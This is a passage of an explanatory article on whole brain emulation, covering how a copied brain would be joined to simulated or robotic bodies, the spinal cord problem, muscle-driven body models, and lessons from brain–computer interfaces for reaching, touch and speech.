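# How brain emulations would act on the world, and what would drive and restrain them

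## What is a brain emulation, and what parts does it need in order to act?

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain would because it reproduces the processes inside it, at some chosen level of detail. Researchers also use the term "whole brain emulation", and popular writers use "uploading". In the usual proposal, technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices, and image every slice finely enough to show single neurons and the synapses (junctions) between them. Software would trace the wiring, and another program would then run the traced brain on a computer. If the copy were good enough, it would keep most of the original person's memories and skills. Nobody has yet done this for a human or any other mammal.

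A living brain acts through nerves and muscles. A copied brain has neither, so whoever runs it must supply a substitute, such as a simulated body, a robot or a connection to a computer network. The copy also lacks a stomach, blood and glands, which send a living brain many of the signals that motivate a person to act. A software model of the body would provide much of what is missing in both cases.

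### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University, took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another machine. They distinguished emulation from simulation, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopt the distinction in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes.

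Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent a plausible answer, because a diary holds far less information than the writer's brain. An emulation would draw on the memory itself, or report that it had none.

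Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Let a brain have a state x(t) that changes from one moment to the next by a rule f, under inputs I, and let g turn the state into outputs O:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A model has a state X, a rule F and a readout G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. The simulation is also an emulation if the model's rule is the same as the brain's (F = f), allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

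This standard is too demanding if taken strictly, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences grow until two systems that began almost alike behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Whatever the emulation does would then be something the original might have done. For example, it could pour tea when the original poured coffee and still be a good copy.

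Choosing the level of detail is hard because nobody knows which details matter. At the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants guessed that a model would have to simulate at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the chemistry inside them. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as open, but the web edition of their work, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, sets a minimum. To count as an emulation, a model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, include different cell types and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. (The full report requires 90 percent of the neurons for a "whole" brain; the web edition requires 95.) A model that meets this minimum is a candidate, and its faithfulness has to be measured separately.

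### How far the work has got

The roundworm *C. elegans* has the smallest brain in the field, with about 300 neurons. Biologists have had its connectome, the map of its neurons and synapses, since 1986, and programmers have since joined models of its nervous system to virtual worm bodies that crawl. Schons writes in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025) that the models' behaviour is still limited in range and often inaccurate.

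Work on fruit flies has gone further than that record suggests. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of more than 127,000 neurons from the connectome of a fly's brain, and tested it successfully against the circuits that real flies use for feeding and grooming. That connectome stopped at the neck, but two newer ones include the nerve cord, the insect's version of a spinal cord. A team led from Harvard and Princeton published one in June 2026, according to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and 'Spinal Cord'*. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes the other, which has 166,700 neurons. Including the nerve cord matters for studying action because researchers can now trace a path from the eyes to the legs in a single animal.

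Coverage is much lower for mammals. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing some 120,000 of them. Researchers have modelled parts of the mouse brain, including a 230,000-neuron column of visual cortex, but Schons knew of no rodent brain model that controlled a realistic body. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. The largest human sample mapped at the same resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that human checkers had fully corrected only 104 of its 16,000 or so identified cells.

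Computing power is a poor guide to progress in brain emulation. Schons reports that researchers have run a basic model the size of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, 120 times slower than real time. The model did not copy any particular person's brain, because there was no human connectome to build it from. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue that the main barrier is measuring one person's brain well enough to know what to put into the model, according to The Brighter Side of News' summary of their review, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain and train it on data that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). By the definitions above, the twin would be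 an emulation only if both its inner workings and its outputs matched a brain's.

In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, estimated that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish were three to eight years away and a human one was "likely a few decades away". Schons gives roughly the same estimate for humans in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Schons led the 2025 report and an Allen Institute scientist co-authored it.

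There is no human emulation to observe, so evidence about how one would act has to come from elsewhere. Models of fly and worm brains show what copied wiring does once it is connected to a body, though a person has roughly 500,000 times as many neurons as a fly and nearly 300 million times as many as a worm. People who use brain–computer interfaces, which turn recorded brain activity into commands for a machine, show that a human brain can act without its own muscles, but their living bodies still make them hungry and tired. Experiments on motivation and self-control, in animals and in patients, show how behaviour changes when one circuit or chemical changes. So far, there are only philosophers' arguments about whether something with no life to lose could want anything.

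### The four parts of a working system

Sandberg and Bostrom divide a complete system into four programs. The *brain emulator* runs the model of the brain and its immediate chemistry. It sends out motor signals and receives sensory signals, along with some readings of the body's condition, such as blood glucose. The *body simulator* turns the motor signals into muscle contractions or movements of a model body, and turns the state of that body into sensory signals. The *environment simulator* maintains the surroundings and calculates how objects respond when the body acts on them and what the body would then see, hear and feel. The *exoself*, a term they took from the novelist Greg Egan, surrounds the other three. It allocates computing power, stores backups and controls access to the outside through firewalls and encryption.

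The parts can fit together in two ways. In the first, everything is software, and the emulation has a virtual body in a virtual world that may be linked to the real one. In the second, the emulation has a physical body, which could be a robot or even a biological body with connections fitted to its nerves. The real world then replaces the environment simulator, and the body simulator becomes just an interface that translates between neural and physical signals. The computer that runs the brain need not be inside the body.

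Sandberg and Bostrom think a brain model could run for a short time with very little of a body. They doubt that a human mind could do so for long, because people deprived of sensation or movement appear to develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. Behaviour also depends on a body. *The embodied brain* (2026), a survey of models that join nervous systems to bodies, describes behaviour as the product of nested feedback loops. A body in a physics simulator closes the first loop, in which the nervous system senses its own movements. Rich surroundings allow a second, in which it senses what those movements have changed. Without these loops, a brain model's motor signals have no effect.

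The body need not be perfect. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an *adequate* simulation, which gives the brain enough of the right information to function and act, from a *convincing* one, which the emulated person could hardly tell from the original. Even a convincing simulation seems to need relatively little computing power. They estimate several hundred trillion operations a second for surroundings that would satisfy all the senses, and about a hundred trillion for a body with all its muscles. Modelling a human brain at the level of firing neurons would take a million trillion, more than a thousand times as much.

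### Reaching for a cup

The first example is a thirsty emulation in the virtual arrangement, with a cup of water in front of it. The environment simulator holds the cup's shape and position and computes the light that reaches the virtual eyes. The body simulator converts this light into the signals a retina would send and passes them to the brain emulator. It also passes on a reading from its model of body chemistry, which shows that the simulated blood has become too salty. Activity spreads through the emulated networks that recognise the cup and prepare a reach, and the brain emulator sends motor signals to the virtual arm.

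The body simulator applies those signals to model muscles, calculates the forces on model bones and moves the arm. Simulated stretch receptors in the muscles and tendons signal the arm's new position to the brain emulator, which adjusts the reach as it happens. When the fingers meet the cup, the environment simulator detects the collision and calculates the forces. For realistic touch, it may have to do this a thousand times a second or more. The body simulator turns the forces into activity in the nerves of the skin, and if the cup begins to slip, the grip tightens. This is a *closed loop*, in which each action changes what the brain senses and so affects the next action.

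Drinking involves a slower feedback loop. After the emulation drinks virtual water, the body simulator has to lower the salt in the simulated blood. Otherwise, the thirst signal will persist or return however much the emulation drinks.

If the emulation controls a robot arm instead, a camera films a real cup and the interface converts the image into retinal signals. The interface also has to map motor signals meant for the many muscles of an arm and hand onto a smaller number of motors. Whether the cup tips now depends on real physics. Pressure sensors in the fingertips and angle sensors in the joints send readings to the interface, which converts them into the signals that skin and tendons would have produced. Both versions of this example leave out the spinal cord, which shapes many of the commands that reach the muscles.

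Timing is harder with a robot body, because the real world can't slow down to keep pace with a slow emulation as a virtual world can. A cup knocked off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, and an emulation running 120 times slower than life would experience that fall as about three thousandths of a second. Thirst is also harder to handle, because the robot has no equivalent. The builders could simulate blood chemistry in software, connect the thirst signal to something the robot does run short of, such as battery charge, or leave the signal out.

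### Why movement needs motivation

An emulation can move an arm to a cup if its motor signals reach the arm, signals about the arm's position come back, and the cup is within range. But these conditions don't explain why the arm moves at all, why it goes to the cup instead of the keyboard beside it, or why it stops if steam is rising from the cup. In a living animal, these behaviors depend in large part on the systems that keep the body alive.

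*Homeostasis* is the regulation that holds bodily quantities near the values life requires. Sweating, for example, keeps a runner's body temperature close to its *set point* of about 37 °C on a hot day. Homeostasis depends on *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal state, as when a full bladder wakes a sleeper. When automatic adjustments like sweating are not enough, the animal has to act, prompted by a *drive*, an internal state that makes it seek or avoid something. Examples are hunger, which makes a person look for food, and fear, which can keep someone out of a dark cellar.

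A *neuromodulator* is a chemical, such as dopamine or serotonin, that changes how whole groups of neurons respond. Noradrenaline is another, and it helps to explain why a driver who has just avoided a crash stays alert to every passing car for some minutes afterwards. *Inhibition* is the suppression of an action or impulse that is already under way or ready to start. A dinner guest who reaches for the last slice of cake, notices the host's child watching and draws back the hand has inhibited a reach. (Neuroscientists also use the word for one neuron quieting another, which is a much smaller event.)

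The new fly connectome suggests that much of behaviour depends on the circuits between the senses and the muscles. Male and female flies largely share their sensory and motor neurons, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology. The differences are concentrated in higher regions associated with decisions and the control of behaviour, where sex-specific circuits route the same sensory information towards different responses. Just under five percent of the neurons in the male brain are found only in males or differ in form between the sexes. The researchers matched this wiring to known fly behaviour but did not run the two brains side by side. Still, the finding suggests that a copy of a brain with every input and output in place could behave wrongly because of a small error in the circuits between them.

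Neuromodulation is "still largely omitted" from present models, Zanichelli and colleagues write, and the electron microscopes that produce most connectomes capture little of the molecular information that would help modelers add it. A complete wiring map could therefore lack much of what makes the same circuit more active at some times than at others. Sandberg and Bostrom counted more than 200 known neuromodulators in 2008. They thought it was probably crucial to model all such interactions, because neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception.

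They were less worried about the rest of the body's chemistry. It involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change no faster than from second to second, so tracking them would take little computing compared with running the brain. Finding out what each compound does to the brain is a separate and much longer job. They left it to the builders to decide whether the emulation should respond realistically to hunger and eating, which would need only simple models of nutrients and hormones, so whoever writes the body simulator would be deciding part of what the emulation wants.

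## Where would the emulated brain end and the artificial body begin?

No sharp line separates a living brain from the body it moves. A command to pick up a cup starts in the brain, changes on its way through the brainstem and spinal cord, and ends in muscles whose strength and springiness also affect what the hand does. Engineers building a body for an emulation have to choose where on that route the copied neurons stop and substitute machinery takes over. That choice determines how much they must invent and how many of the person's physical skills survive.

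### From the cortex to the muscles and back

Several brain regions prepare a reach for a cup before the arm moves. Areas towards the top and back of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, work out where the cup is relative to the hand. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select one action over others. The primary motor cortex, a strip that runs roughly from ear to ear, then sends much of the command to move.

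*Descending neurons* carry commands from the brain to the circuits that move the body. On each side, about a million of their fibres run from the cortex to the spinal cord. Most end on interneurons, local cells that combine the command with signals from elsewhere. A minority connect directly to the cells that drive the muscles, especially those of the hand, which probably helps explain why people can move their fingers so precisely. Other descending neurons start in the brainstem and control posture, so that the back and legs brace when the arm reaches out.

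The last neural link between brain and muscle is the *motor neuron*, whose fibre runs to the muscle and makes part of it contract. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar*, an essay on why models of the brain need bodies, calls motor neurons the "final common output" of all the circuits that control movement. Most are in the spinal cord, but those for the eyes, face and tongue are in the brainstem.

Sense organs in the muscles, tendons and skin send back signals about muscle length, tension and contact. Some of these signals produce a response without involving the brain. If the cup is heavier than it looked, the arm sags and stretches the biceps, and a circuit in the spinal cord makes the biceps pull harder within about 30 milliseconds. This response is a *reflex*, and the same kind of circuit produces the knee jerk.

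The spinal cord also contains *central pattern generators*, networks that produce a rhythm without receiving one. Cats whose cord has been cut above the circuits for the hind legs can still step with those legs on a moving treadmill, though they usually need training or drugs to do it. The brain can therefore start the rhythm, set the speed and steer without timing every muscle in every stride. The Transmitter points out that walking on uneven ground also requires feedback from the legs, which the animal has to combine with the rhythm and the brain's commands.

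### How the brain predicts its own movements

Sensory feedback always reaches the brain late. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel from the motor cortex to the hand and about as long to come back, and visual feedback takes longer. A quick reach may last only 300 or 400 milliseconds. A brain that steered by feedback alone would overshoot, like someone adjusting a shower with slow pipes who keeps turning the tap after the water is hot enough.

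The brain appears to get round the delay by prediction. When it issues a motor command, it also sends a copy of the command, the *efference copy*, to its own sensory and predictive circuits. A *forward model* is a neural circuit that uses this copy to work out what the body is about to do. Let x̂(t) be the brain's current estimate of the arm's position and speed, and let u(t) be the command. The forward model then computes

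x̂(t+1) = m(x̂(t), u(t)),  ŷ(t+1) = h(x̂(t+1))

Here m is a learned rule for how the arm responds, and h gives the sensations that should follow. When the real sensations y arrive, the brain uses the difference y − ŷ to correct its estimate and, over many movements, to improve m. Much of this computation seems to happen in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

If you press gently on the side of one eye through the lid, the scene appears to jump, because the eye has moved without a command from the brain. Your eye muscles turn the eye much further several times a second, but the scene stays still because the brain predicts the effect of its own commands. The same kind of prediction explains why it's hard to tickle yourself.

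An emulation would start with a rule m that describes the original person's body. If the new arm were heavier, the rule's predictions would be wrong. Experiments suggest that people can correct such errors quickly. In a standard experiment, volunteers reach for targets while holding a motorised handle that pushes the hand sideways. Their paths curve at first but are nearly straight after a few hundred reaches. When the experimenter switches the push off, the paths curve the other way, so the volunteers must have learned to anticipate the push, not just stiffened the arm. An emulation might adapt to a moderate change in weight or strength about as fast, but only if its synapses can still change as a living brain's do.

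### Three places to cut

Engineers could hand over to the artificial body early, at the *intended movement in the cortex*. They would need a decoder (a program that translates neural activity into a command for a device) and a machine that could carry out the command without further help from the brain. Reading the activity would be easy in an emulation, since the state of every modelled neuron is already in the computer's memory, but working out what the activity means would be harder.

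The machine's own software would have to control balance, grip and recovery from a stumble, so the emulation would lose whatever the brainstem and spinal cord contribute to those skills. Some skills would probably survive, though a skater's balance is less likely to than handwriting. A person's handwriting keeps its character whether they write on paper with their fingers or on a blackboard with their whole arm, so part of that skill must lie above the level of particular muscles.

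The emulation could also end further down, at the neck, where the brain's signals enter the spinal cord. This would keep the brain's full output, including the brainstem's commands for posture. But engineers would have to supply a spinal cord as well as muscles and bones, and connect each descending fibre to the right place in the cord. The emulation would also lose the skills stored in the original cord.

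This cut would affect some parts of the body much more than others. A scan that included the brainstem would capture the motor neurons for the eyes, face, tongue and voice box. With a suitable head and a supply of simulated breath, an emulation might be able to look around and talk in its own accent while it still could not lift a hand. (Breathing itself depends on motor neurons in the cord.)

The last practical place to end the emulation is at the motor neurons, after the copied spinal cord has processed the brain's commands. Engineers then supply only muscles, a skeleton and sense organs, and almost all the learned skill in the nervous system survives. But the commands would still be tuned to the person's old muscles, so a robot with motors at its joints would need them translated. An interface could simulate muscles, calculate the turning force they would exert at each joint, and tell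 the motors to apply it.

Sensory signals also have to enter the emulation, wherever its outgoing signals leave. If the emulation includes the spinal cord, an artificial stretch sensor can feed the same cells that a real one would; otherwise, the engineers must also imitate the cord's processing. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that signals introduced directly into the brain emulation would have to "make sense as neural signals". They expected adding sights or sounds through the body model to be much easier.

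### The spinal cord problem

Sandberg and Bostrom thought the spinal cord was probably more than the cable with a few fixed reflexes that people often picture. They cited evidence that spinal neurons learn, and that the networks for standing and stepping are too flexible to be hardwired. If so, copying only the brain would leave behind some of the person's learned control of the body.

Sandberg and Bostrom considered using one generic spinal cord for everybody. Technicians would need to scan and emulate only one, then find a way to attach it to each new brain. The brain and cord might gradually adapt to each other, but they guessed this could take as long as rehabilitation after an injury, or months of the emulation's own time. The simulated body would be "essentially paralysed" until then. They did not think this would threaten anyone's identity, since people with spinal injuries remain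 the same people. But it would make the emulation much less useful, and they thought it might hold back the development of animal models for brain emulation.

The estimate of months rests on an imperfect analogy with patients in rehabilitation. A patient has a damaged spinal cord, while the emulation would have a healthy one with unfamiliar connections. The emulation could therefore learn faster than the patient, but it could also learn more slowly, because the patient's surviving fibres still run to roughly the right places.

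A generic cord would also have to handle sensation and the automatic control of organs, as well as movement. *A cellular taxonomy of the adult human spinal cord* (2023) sorted the cord's cells by the genes they use and found 35 clusters of neurons. Members of the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, have already simulated spinal circuits to find out how electrical stimulation could help injured patients walk, according to CORDIS's *When virtual brain models meet real and simulated robot bodies*.

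The obvious alternative is to copy the person's own spinal cord. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it has 13.5 million neurons, about one for every 6,000 in the brain, and weighs 2.5 percent as much as the brain. They called the extra work of scanning and running it negligible. More recent counts suggest that the cord has perhaps 200 million neurons, which would still be equal to only about 0.25 percent of the brain's total.

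Leaving the cord out deliberately therefore seems hard to justify. The usual scanning method destroys the tissue, so if nobody preserves the cord at the time, it is lost permanently, along with whatever it had learned. Including it mainly means extending the surgery and preservation to the spine as well as the skull. The roadmap raises a similar worry about the retina and about the clusters of neurons outside the brain and cord that help run the organs.

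### What a body cost in 2008

With the spinal cord in place, the remaining parts are mechanical and chemical. The roadmap distinguishes an adequate body, which lets an emulation function, from a convincing one, which feels like the original. Simulating them involves two very different computing tasks. For an adequate body, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed to a model with 200 rigid bones and more than 300 independent joint movements, which already ran on an ordinary workstation.

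Sandberg and Bostrom based their figure for a convincing body, about a hundred trillion operations a second, on a simulation of soft tissue. The simulation modelled 30 muscles of the upper limb as a mesh of a million tetrahedra, and a single processor took 240 seconds to compute each frame. They multiplied the computation by 20 to cover the body's 600 or so muscles. One high-end consumer graphics card now has a nominal peak of about the same speed, so the figure no longer looks large.

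The computing power needed for convincing surroundings can be estimated sense by sense. Realistic moving pictures would need 500 to 1,000 trillion operations a second if the computer drew every frame in full. It could draw much less, because the eye sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze. Computing all the sound waves in a two-metre cube of air would take up to 16 trillion operations a second. The simulation could also contain some errors, because people accept a change of 20 percent in an object's length when they aren't paying direct attention to it, and 3 percent when they are.

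Sandberg and Bostrom did not expect the body to be a major bottleneck, but they warned that standing and walking, which look simple, might need complex models because mechanics and nerve signals interact closely in them. A newly started emulation might also need time to learn to use its body.

### What simulated human bodies can do now

Researchers have since built human bodies that move only when their muscles pull. In most of these models, each muscle receives one number u between 0 and 1, which stands for the signal from its motor neurons. The muscle's activation a follows that number with a delay, rising over roughly 10 milliseconds and falling over roughly 40. Its force F is then

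F = F_max · [a · p(l) · q(v) + s(l)]

where F_max is the muscle's greatest strength, p(l) and q(v) adjust the pull for its length l and speed of shortening v, and s(l) is the passive tension of stretched tissue. A physics program adds up the forces on the bones and works out the motion. An emulation cut at the motor neurons could connect to such a body at u, although a living muscle receives separate pulses from many motor neurons, often hundreds, and the model reduces them all to one number.

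The largest of these bodies has 700 muscle units. Wei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity*, trained artificial neural networks to drive it. "Emulation" in the title means imitating movement, and no brain was copied. At each step, the software compared the model's posture with a recording of a real person and rewarded the network when the error was small. After training, the average error at each joint was at most two degrees for walking and at most seven for cartwheels, spin kicks and backflips. Training on one running sequence took seven hours on a single consumer graphics card.

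*Towards Embodied AI with MuscleMimic* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used fewer muscles, 416, but trained one network on 972 recorded movements instead of a new one for each. The network then completed about 93 percent of 108 movements it had not practised, mostly walking, running and turning. An earlier model with 290 muscles, *KINESIS* (2025), learned the same kinds of movement, but Li and colleagues report that its training took about ten days on slower hardware.

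All this is good evidence that a computer can run an adequate human body, but much weaker evidence that a copied brain could use one. The networks receive the recorded posture to match next, so they never have to decide where to go. Wei and colleagues also give their network instant, noise-free feedback and simulated muscles that never tire, whereas a human motor system constantly has to cope with delay, noise and fatigue.

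The muscles also don't have to work as a person's do. Li and colleagues' model matched human joint angles closely, with an average correlation of 0.90, but its muscle activity had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.6 with electrical recordings from the leg muscles of people walking. When Wei and colleagues rewarded their network only for correct movement, the correlation with recorded muscle activity was 0.48. When they also rewarded it for matching the recordings, the correlation rose to 0.97, yet the body walked in almost the same way. A person has many more muscles than the movement requires, so very different patterns of muscle activity can produce the same step.

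Restricting the controller to human patterns of muscle use can make a simulated body move more naturally. In *Muscle Synergy Priors Enhance Biomechanical Fidelity in Predictive Musculoskeletal Locomotion Simulation*, Park, Ahn and Choi (2026) used a few walking trials to identify muscle synergies, groups of muscles that people tend to activate together. They let their network control only these groups, not each muscle separately. The model's knees then bent more naturally than those of an unrestricted model, and its muscle timing mostly fell within the range of variation between people. *Reflex-Informed Neuromuscular Reinforcement Learning for Muscle-Driven Locomotion* (2026) describes muscle-driven simulation as a mature foundation and reports that researchers have increasingly turned to controller design. In an emulation, the controller would be the copied brain and spinal cord.

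### How much body would be enough?

Sandberg expects fairly crude bodies to work. He told Gizmodo that an emulation would not need accurate muscle nutrition or a mechanical model of every inch of intestine, and that it could probably do without a spleen. Clever sound processing could replace the physics of the outer ear. Simulating hormones should take little computing power, though he thought it would be hard to find out what controls their production.

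He also gave examples of shortcuts that would fail. People see by moving their eyes from point to point, so feeding a picture straight into the visual cortex would not reproduce normal sight. Fear would feel different without a fluttering stomach. A body without momentum would probably move too fast to control, and an extra pair of arms would require new cortex and a lot of practice.

The case against crude bodies starts from the fact that nervous systems evolved together with the bodies they control. The Transmitter's essay describes a dead trout that ripples in a current and surges upstream towards a rock, moved entirely by the interaction between its flexible body and the swirling water. A living trout's brain can rely on this effect, so a copy of that brain in a stiff body might send the right commands and still swim badly. *Mus siliconus* (2026), a proposal for a digital mouse, goes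 further and argues that researchers should build brain, body and surroundings as one interacting system rather than model each part separately.

These positions are closer than they look, because the trout example requires only a body with the right mass and flexibility, which a fairly simple model can include without simulating organs such as the spleen. The Transmitter's essay also points out that the nervous system has natural bottlenecks, such as the motor neurons, and that modellers can build the parts on either side at different levels of detail. This supports placing the boundary at the motor neurons, with a detailed nervous system on one side and a much simpler body on the other.

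A simple body can leave out something the brain relies on. Li and colleagues gave their model tendons that could not stretch, whereas a real jumper stores energy in stretched tendons. To get a good vertical jump, they had to make every muscle five times stronger. *The embodied brain* notes that modellers often have to guess how much force a given command should produce, because this is hard to measure.

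An artificial network can work around such errors because it learns to control whatever body it gets, but a copied brain would arrive with habits learned in one particular body. If the new biceps were twice as strong as the old one and the triceps were unchanged, a command that used to bring a cup of water to the lips might throw the water over the emulation's shoulder. The brain could relearn the movement, as the volunteers with the motorised handle did, but adjusting to errors in every muscle at once would be much harder than adjusting to a sideways push on one hand.

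Engineers could make an artificial body easier to use by fitting it to the brain. The strength of a simulated muscle is a number in a program, so they could measure the person's limbs and strength in advance and adjust the model until familiar movements came out right. Sandberg guessed that new emulations would do much of this themselves, and told Gizmodo that "being a body emulation consultant will be a lucrative job".

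## What do people who act through brain–computer interfaces show?

People with paralysis have used brain–computer interfaces to move robotic arms, hold conversations and fly a virtual drone. They have lost most of their muscle control, usually because of a broken neck, a brainstem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys motor neurons). They are the closest human comparison for an emulation, which would have a motor cortex but no muscles of its own.

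The most capable interfaces require a surgeon to place small arrays of electrodes, each about 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of the motor cortex that used to move the hand or the mouth. When the person tries to move, the neurons there still fire, even though the body part stays still or barely twitches. The electrodes pick up the neurons' electrical pulses, or *spikes*, and a decoder translates them into a command, as it would for an emulation that ended at the cortex.

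### How a decoder works

Many neurons in the arm area of the motor cortex fire fastest when a person intends to move in one particular direction, called the neuron's *preferred direction*. They fire more slowly the further the intended movement is from it. A common approximation for neuron i is

rᵢ = b + k cos(θ − θᵢ)

where rᵢ is its firing rate, b its baseline rate, k the amount by which the rate can rise or fall, θ the intended direction and θᵢ the preferred direction.

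For example, four neurons might have preferred directions of right, up, left and down, each with a baseline of 20 spikes a second and a modulation k of 10. The person intends to move up and to the right, at 45 degrees. The decoder subtracts the baseline from each neuron's firing rate and draws an arrow as long as the difference, pointing in the neuron's preferred direction if the result is positive and the opposite way if it is negative.

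| Preferred direction | Spikes a second | Difference from baseline | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27 | +7 | 7 to the right |
| Up | 27 | +7 | 7 up |
| Left | 13 | −7 | 7 to the right |
| Down | 13 | −7 | 7 up |

The arrows add up to 14 to the right and 14 up, which is a movement at 45 degrees. The neurons that prefer left and down help by firing less, which is evidence for movement the other way.

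Real neurons are much less regular. A decoder has to update many times a second, and in a tenth of a second a neuron that averages 27 spikes a second will often produce two or three. If the decoder has the other three rates exactly right, the arrow points to about 40 degrees when the neuron that prefers right produces three spikes, and to 63 degrees when it produces two. A robotic arm that relied on four neurons would wobble badly, but with hundreds of neurons, many of these errors cancel.

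Most recent decoders use artificial neural networks instead of adding arrows, but they still have to learn which activity goes with which intention. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained their decoder in two steps with a 69-year-old man who had 192 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. He first watched an animated hand and tried to move his own fingers in time with it, so each recording was paired with a known movement. The network learned from these pairs to convert recordings into finger velocities. He then steered the animated fingers towards targets himself, and the software treated every movement away from a target as an error to correct.

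The team also tested how the number of electrodes affected accuracy. They measured a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the part of each decoded movement that pointed the intended way with the part that strayed sideways. The ratio grew roughly as N^m, where N is the number of electrodes and m was between 0.34 and 0.43, so doubling the electrodes improved it by 27 to 35 percent. The gains had not levelled off at 192 electrodes. Software could read every modelled neuron in an emulation, which suggests that decoding its movements could be considerably more accurate than any implant allows.

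### Robotic arms and artificial touch

The best-known early demonstration came in 2012, when Leigh Hochberg and colleagues reported that a woman who had had a brainstem stroke 15 years earlier could drink coffee with a robotic arm. She succeeded in four of six attempts, according to the review *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation*. In other tests, she touched the target object in 76 percent of attempts and grasped it in 47 percent. A second participant touched it in 96 percent and grasped it in 62 percent. The woman's motor cortex could evidently still produce usable commands after 15 years of near-total paralysis.

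Jennifer Collinger and colleagues soon gave another woman much finer control. With two 96-electrode arrays, she could move a robotic hand through space, turn it and close it, using seven independent movements. *A Brain-Controlled Quadruped Robot*, which reviews this work, notes that she later controlled ten, after the decoder began to read commands for different hand shapes. *Distinct Neural Modes Carry Information About Attempted Grasp Timing and Force* (2026) reports that separate patterns of cortical activity carry information about when a person tries to grasp and how hard. One of its two participants had lived with his implants for eight to nine years by then.

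The early participants touched objects more reliably than they grasped them, probably in part because they had to judge contact by eye. In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (2021), Sharlene Flesher and colleagues added a second set of electrodes in their participant's somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, and used small currents to make him feel contact. The median time he took to grasp and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site. Only one person took part, so the size of the benefit for others is uncertain.

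Later researchers have tried to make the artificial signals more like natural ones. Nerves in the skin respond strongly when an object makes or breaks contact, and more weakly while it stays put. The review *The Next Frontier in Neuroprosthetics* describes a 2023 experiment that imitated this, with strong stimulation at contact and release and less in between. *Biomimetic stimulation patterns drive natural artificial touch percepts using intracortical microstimulation* (Hobbs, Greenspon and colleagues, 2025) reports that such patterns can produce touch that feels natural. *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (Verbaarschot, Karapetyan and colleagues, 2025) describes stimulation tailored to convey how an object feels as well as contact itself.

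Most artificial touch still takes practice, because the person has to learn what each sensation means for the grip. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training‐Free Regulation of Grasping by Intracortical Tactile Feedback Designed via S1‐M1 Communication*, looked for a way to avoid this practice. They recorded how the touch area and the motor cortex communicate while macaques grasped objects of different textures and weights, then based their stimulation on that pathway.

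An emulation's builders would have much better access to neurons than these surgeons. An electrode excites whatever cells and fibres lie near its tip, while software could set the activity of one modelled neuron at a time. The builders would still have to know what neural activity a cup produces when a living hand holds it. Flesher's result suggests that an emulation with no sense of touch could still use a robot arm, but slowly.

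### Speaking through an implant

Speech is now the most thoroughly tested use of these interfaces. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with ALS who used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He had 256 electrodes in the area of motor cortex that controls speech. As he tried to talk, a neural network estimated every 80 milliseconds which speech sound he was attempting, and a language model turned the sounds into the most likely sequence of words from a 125,000-word vocabulary. A synthetic version of his old voice could then read the sentence aloud.

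He averaged 56 words a minute, whereas he had managed between six and seven with a head-controlled mouse or through people trained to understand his speech. He also moved a computer cursor by imagining hand movements, which the software decoded from the same electrodes in the speech area. He kept a full-time job, wrote emails and browsed the internet without a robot or a simulated body.

When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the decoder got more than 99 percent of words right. His own conversation was harder to decode. He marked 53 percent of his 183,060 sentences as correct straight away, fixed another 13 percent himself and rated 26 percent as mostly correct, including "very decision because you will see so many jokes".

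That sentence illustrates a risk of relying on a language model. The model fills gaps with likely words, so its mistakes can be fluent, and a listener may not notice them. An emulation that talked through the same kind of decoder could appear to say things it never meant. It would need to see its words and have a way to correct them, as Card's participant did.

### What changes when the brain is a copy

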